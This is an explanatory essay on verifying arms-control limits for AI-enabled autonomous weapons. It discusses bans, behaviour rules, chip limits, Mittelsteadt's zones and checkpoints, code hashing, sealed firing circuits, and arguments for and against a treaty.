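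Russia and Ukraine are very unlikely to accept such a ban during their war. Ukraine came to rely on small attack drones partly because it was short of artillery shells. A country at peace has less to lose from a ban, but its generals have seen how useful these drones are in Ukraine.

The comparison with missiles also has a practical flaw, because medium-range missiles have no civilian version. Anyone can buy a camera drone, and Islamic State fighters turned such drones into bombers in Mosul. An army could therefore obey the ban in peacetime and arm civilian drones within days of a war starting. It would at least begin the war without millions of weapons in storage or factories designed to make them. The ban would also be simple, and Lamberth and Scharre find that armies at war have generally respected complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

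### Rules on behaviour and on chips

Governments could also regulate a weapon's observable behavior. For example, they could agree on how close an armed, uncrewed ship may come to other vessels and how it must signal before it uses force. Each navy could write its own software, as long as its ships followed these rules. This approach seems most useful at sea in peacetime, when other ships are watching and nobody is trying to hide.

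A witness to a drone attack can see the drone dive at a lorry but cannot see whether a pilot or a program chose the lorry. Some uses of AI, such as advising the commanders of nuclear forces, cannot be observed at all. A software update can also change a ship's behaviour overnight.

Rules on behaviour can also break down by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An autonomous weapon that misidentified a target could start a similar exchange, and its owner might struggle to prove that the attack was a mistake.

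The fourth response, limiting computing hardware, appeals to Lamberth and Scharre because it can work despite some smuggling, since a few chips are not enough to train a very large model. They acknowledge that the limit loses most of its effect once a model exists. Other developers released open equivalents of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, within 14 and 15 months. A limit on large clusters would not affect the quadcopter, because its detector is so small.

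### Keeping AI away from the trigger

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, looks for a way to make inspections less intrusive. If inspectors can show that any AI on a drone has no way to fire the weapon, they do not need to know whether the drone contains AI or how good that AI is.

A drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, sensors, fuel management and weapon release. Mittelsteadt would divide these into two kinds of zone. A "quarantine zone" stays secret, and inspectors assume that AI controls everything in it. A "verification zone" is open to inspectors. If the rule were that a person must approve every attack, the weapon-release system would be a verification zone.

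Inspectors would then trace every instruction that can reach the release system. The drone fails if any instruction can come from a quarantine zone, because AI might then be able to fire. It passes if every instruction comes from an open zone that contains no AI and inspectors can trace each one back to a person.

The simplest way to separate the zones is to have no wire between them. Where they have to communicate, a short program called a checkpoint would pass only certain messages from certain sources. It could let a secret navigation system send a target's coordinates but block an order to fire from that system. Inspectors would have to read the code of the checkpoint and the release system, but not the millions of lines around them.

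On the quadcopter, the release system would accept an order only from the radio receiver, and only with a code from the operator's console. The checkpoint would therefore reject an order to drop the bomb from the flight computer, even after the engineer's update. To cheat, the army would have to change the checkpoint, a small program that inspectors have already read and recorded.

Two gaps remain. First, a program on the operator's console could send the approval code as easily as a person could. Inspectors would have to examine the console as well, and even then they could not be sure that someone had looked at the image before pressing the button. Second, some drones are themselves the weapon. A Molniya attacks by flying into its target, so its steering system acts as the trigger. A checkpoint could require a person to arm the explosive, but the software could then steer the drone into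 anything. The zones therefore suit large drones that release missiles or bombs better than the cheap one-way drones that Russia and Ukraine build in huge numbers.

Mittelsteadt accepts that most existing weapons are too interconnected to divide into zones, so engineers would have to design new ones that can be. Checkpoints might slow a weapon down. Giving a rival access to the code that fires the weapon also makes that code easier to hack.

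Inspectors could instead look only at hardware. If the release system has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. *AI Verification* cites a forecast that specialised chips would soon account for 70 per cent of AI processors, which would make AI systems easier to recognise. Mittelsteadt warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, and the method has since become weaker still. The Orange Pi 5 board from the Russian drone has AI circuits built into a general-purpose processor that hobbyists buy for many other purposes, so inspectors who found such a chip would learn little about what the drone uses it for.

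### Detecting a later change

Mittelsteadt proposes dealing with updates by keeping a cryptographic hash of the approved code, which is a short string of characters computed from a file of any length. One common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and changing a single letter would produce a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, so an inspector can store a weapon's hash without learning the weapon's secrets. A different hash on the next visit would show that someone had changed the code.

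Checking the program's hash during a visit would not catch an army that restored the approved program beforehand. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests a device that computes the hash from time to time and broadcasts it. The army would have to be unable to deceive this device. Otherwise, it could keep an untouched copy of the approved program on the drone for the device to read while the drone ran a different one.

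Legitimate updates would also create a lot of work for inspectors. If an army had 50 types of drone and updated each once a month, inspectors would have to approve 600 new versions a year. Before the pandemic, the entire chemical weapons inspectorate made about 240 industrial visits a year. The zones would reduce this work because inspectors would need to hash only the checkpoint and the release system, so the army could change its navigation software every night without their approval.

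Mittelsteadt also considers scrambling the code so that it still runs but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could then keep a full copy and compare it with later versions. An expert could crack the best scrambling methods of the time in only about a day, so hashing looked safer.

Another proposal would check a drone's software without access to its code. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals as they work, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor on the drone could learn the pattern that the approved software produces and alert inspectors if it changed. Research funded by the Pentagon had already used a similar method to detect malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Detection would be harder on a battlefield, because jammers, radar and power lines interfere with the signals, and chips change as they age. Even if the sensor raised a false alarm on only one drone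 in 1,000 each day, a fleet of 10,000 would produce ten a day.

### Building the limit into hardware

Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting the critical code in a part that nobody can rewrite, such as read-only memory or a chip designed for one task. On the quadcopter, a small circuit could block the current to the bomb release until it received the operator's code. No update could change the circuit, so the army would have to open the drone and replace the part.

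Storing a weapon's limits in a circuit that cannot be rewritten would give inspectors a physical object to check, which they understand better than software. They could put a seal over the circuit, as nuclear inspectors do with containers, and check it later. For an aircraft like the Reaper, which costs millions of dollars, the extra work might be acceptable. But Ukraine built about 6,000 drones a day in 2024, many of them in small workshops that solder in whatever parts they can get. Inspectors could not seal them all, and a technician could bypass the circuit with a piece of wire. An army would also be unable to correct mistakes in the circuit's code.

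Some of the necessary technology already exists for other purposes. Many processors, including Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, can block software from starting if it lacks a valid digital signature. But the owner holds the signing key, so an army could sign its own forbidden update. A treaty could require a second signature from inspectors, but a rival government might then be able to delay an urgent repair during a war.

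Progress towards tools made for arms control seems to have been slow. Five years after Mittelsteadt, Fujimoto and Benz still found nothing for AI comparable to the neutron test for missiles. Researchers are learning to trace how neural networks reach their answers, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept. The zones have an advantage because inspectors need to understand only the wiring around the AI.

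### The case against an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should not attempt such agreements. They expect China to sign and cheat. In their view, American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, but the Chinese Communist Party would ignore it whenever that suited the party. They cite Soviet violations during the Cold War and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish. They also argue that China wants an agreement because it is behind and a slower race would help it catch up.

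They consider verification practically impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They say that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs will last another five to ten years.

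The concern about unequal compliance is serious for autonomous weapons. A democracy that secretly updated its drones would need hundreds of technicians to keep quiet, and a journalist or legislator might find out. An authoritarian government would run less risk of exposure. This is a reason to reject a treaty that relies on trust. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that requires sealed firing circuits, because a broken seal would be equally clear evidence of tampering in any country.

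Their alternative, denying chips, does not solve the problem of small drones. It may slow the development of large models, which is their main concern, but Russia can guide a drone with a $150 Chinese board. They also admit that current enforcement has many gaps. And denial can continue alongside a treaty. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the two countries' negotiations to limit missiles.

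Fujimoto and Benz also think that verification is not ready, but conclude that AI researchers should help build it. Their paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, calls for research into which parts of a military system, such as code, training data or logs, states could safely show one another. It also suggests that a state might benefit if its enemies kept people in charge of their weapons, because a machine's mistake could start a war that neither side wanted. They concede that the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent and that military AI is probably harder to check than biological weapons.

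One proposal is for researchers to test whether computing power is more closely linked to danger in military AI than in AI generally, as its proponents suspect. If it is, limits on military computing could form the basis of a treaty. Such limits look doubtful for drones because they would miss the small detectors that drones carry. The link may be stronger for systems that plan operations.

### Rules without inspectors

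Campaigners for a treaty need not wait for any of this technology if a ban can work without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that states need enough transparency to judge one another's conduct, but that this does not always require a formal verification system. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have no routine inspections, though members must report on the destruction of their stockpiles.

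The CCW's ban on blinding lasers, agreed in 1995, may be the closest model. It defines the weapons by their purpose, prohibiting the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and sets no limit on their power. States have respected it so far. A rule on autonomous weapons could likewise prohibit those designed to attack people without human approval, which is one of the main aims of Stop Killer Robots.

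Blinding lasers were easy to give up, however, because armies had hardly begun to use them and had other ways to disable soldiers. Countries may abandon a ban when the weapon seems useful again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the mine ban treaty since 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. Guided drones are already more valuable to armies than blinding lasers ever were. Weapons that choose their own targets are less common, so there may still be time to ban them.

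A norm also depends on people noticing when someone breaks it. Doctors can recognise eyes burned by a laser, and a mine stays in the ground where people can find it. Fear of retaliation helped to restrain the use of gas, but that fear weakens if the enemy cannot tell whether a program or a person chose the target.

Investigators could sometimes learn from wreckage how a weapon had operated, as they did at Zaporizhzhia, but not if the army had encrypted its files. A treaty could require armies to record each human approval and produce the record after a disputed attack. But the accused army would hold the only copy and could alter it as easily as it could alter the drone.
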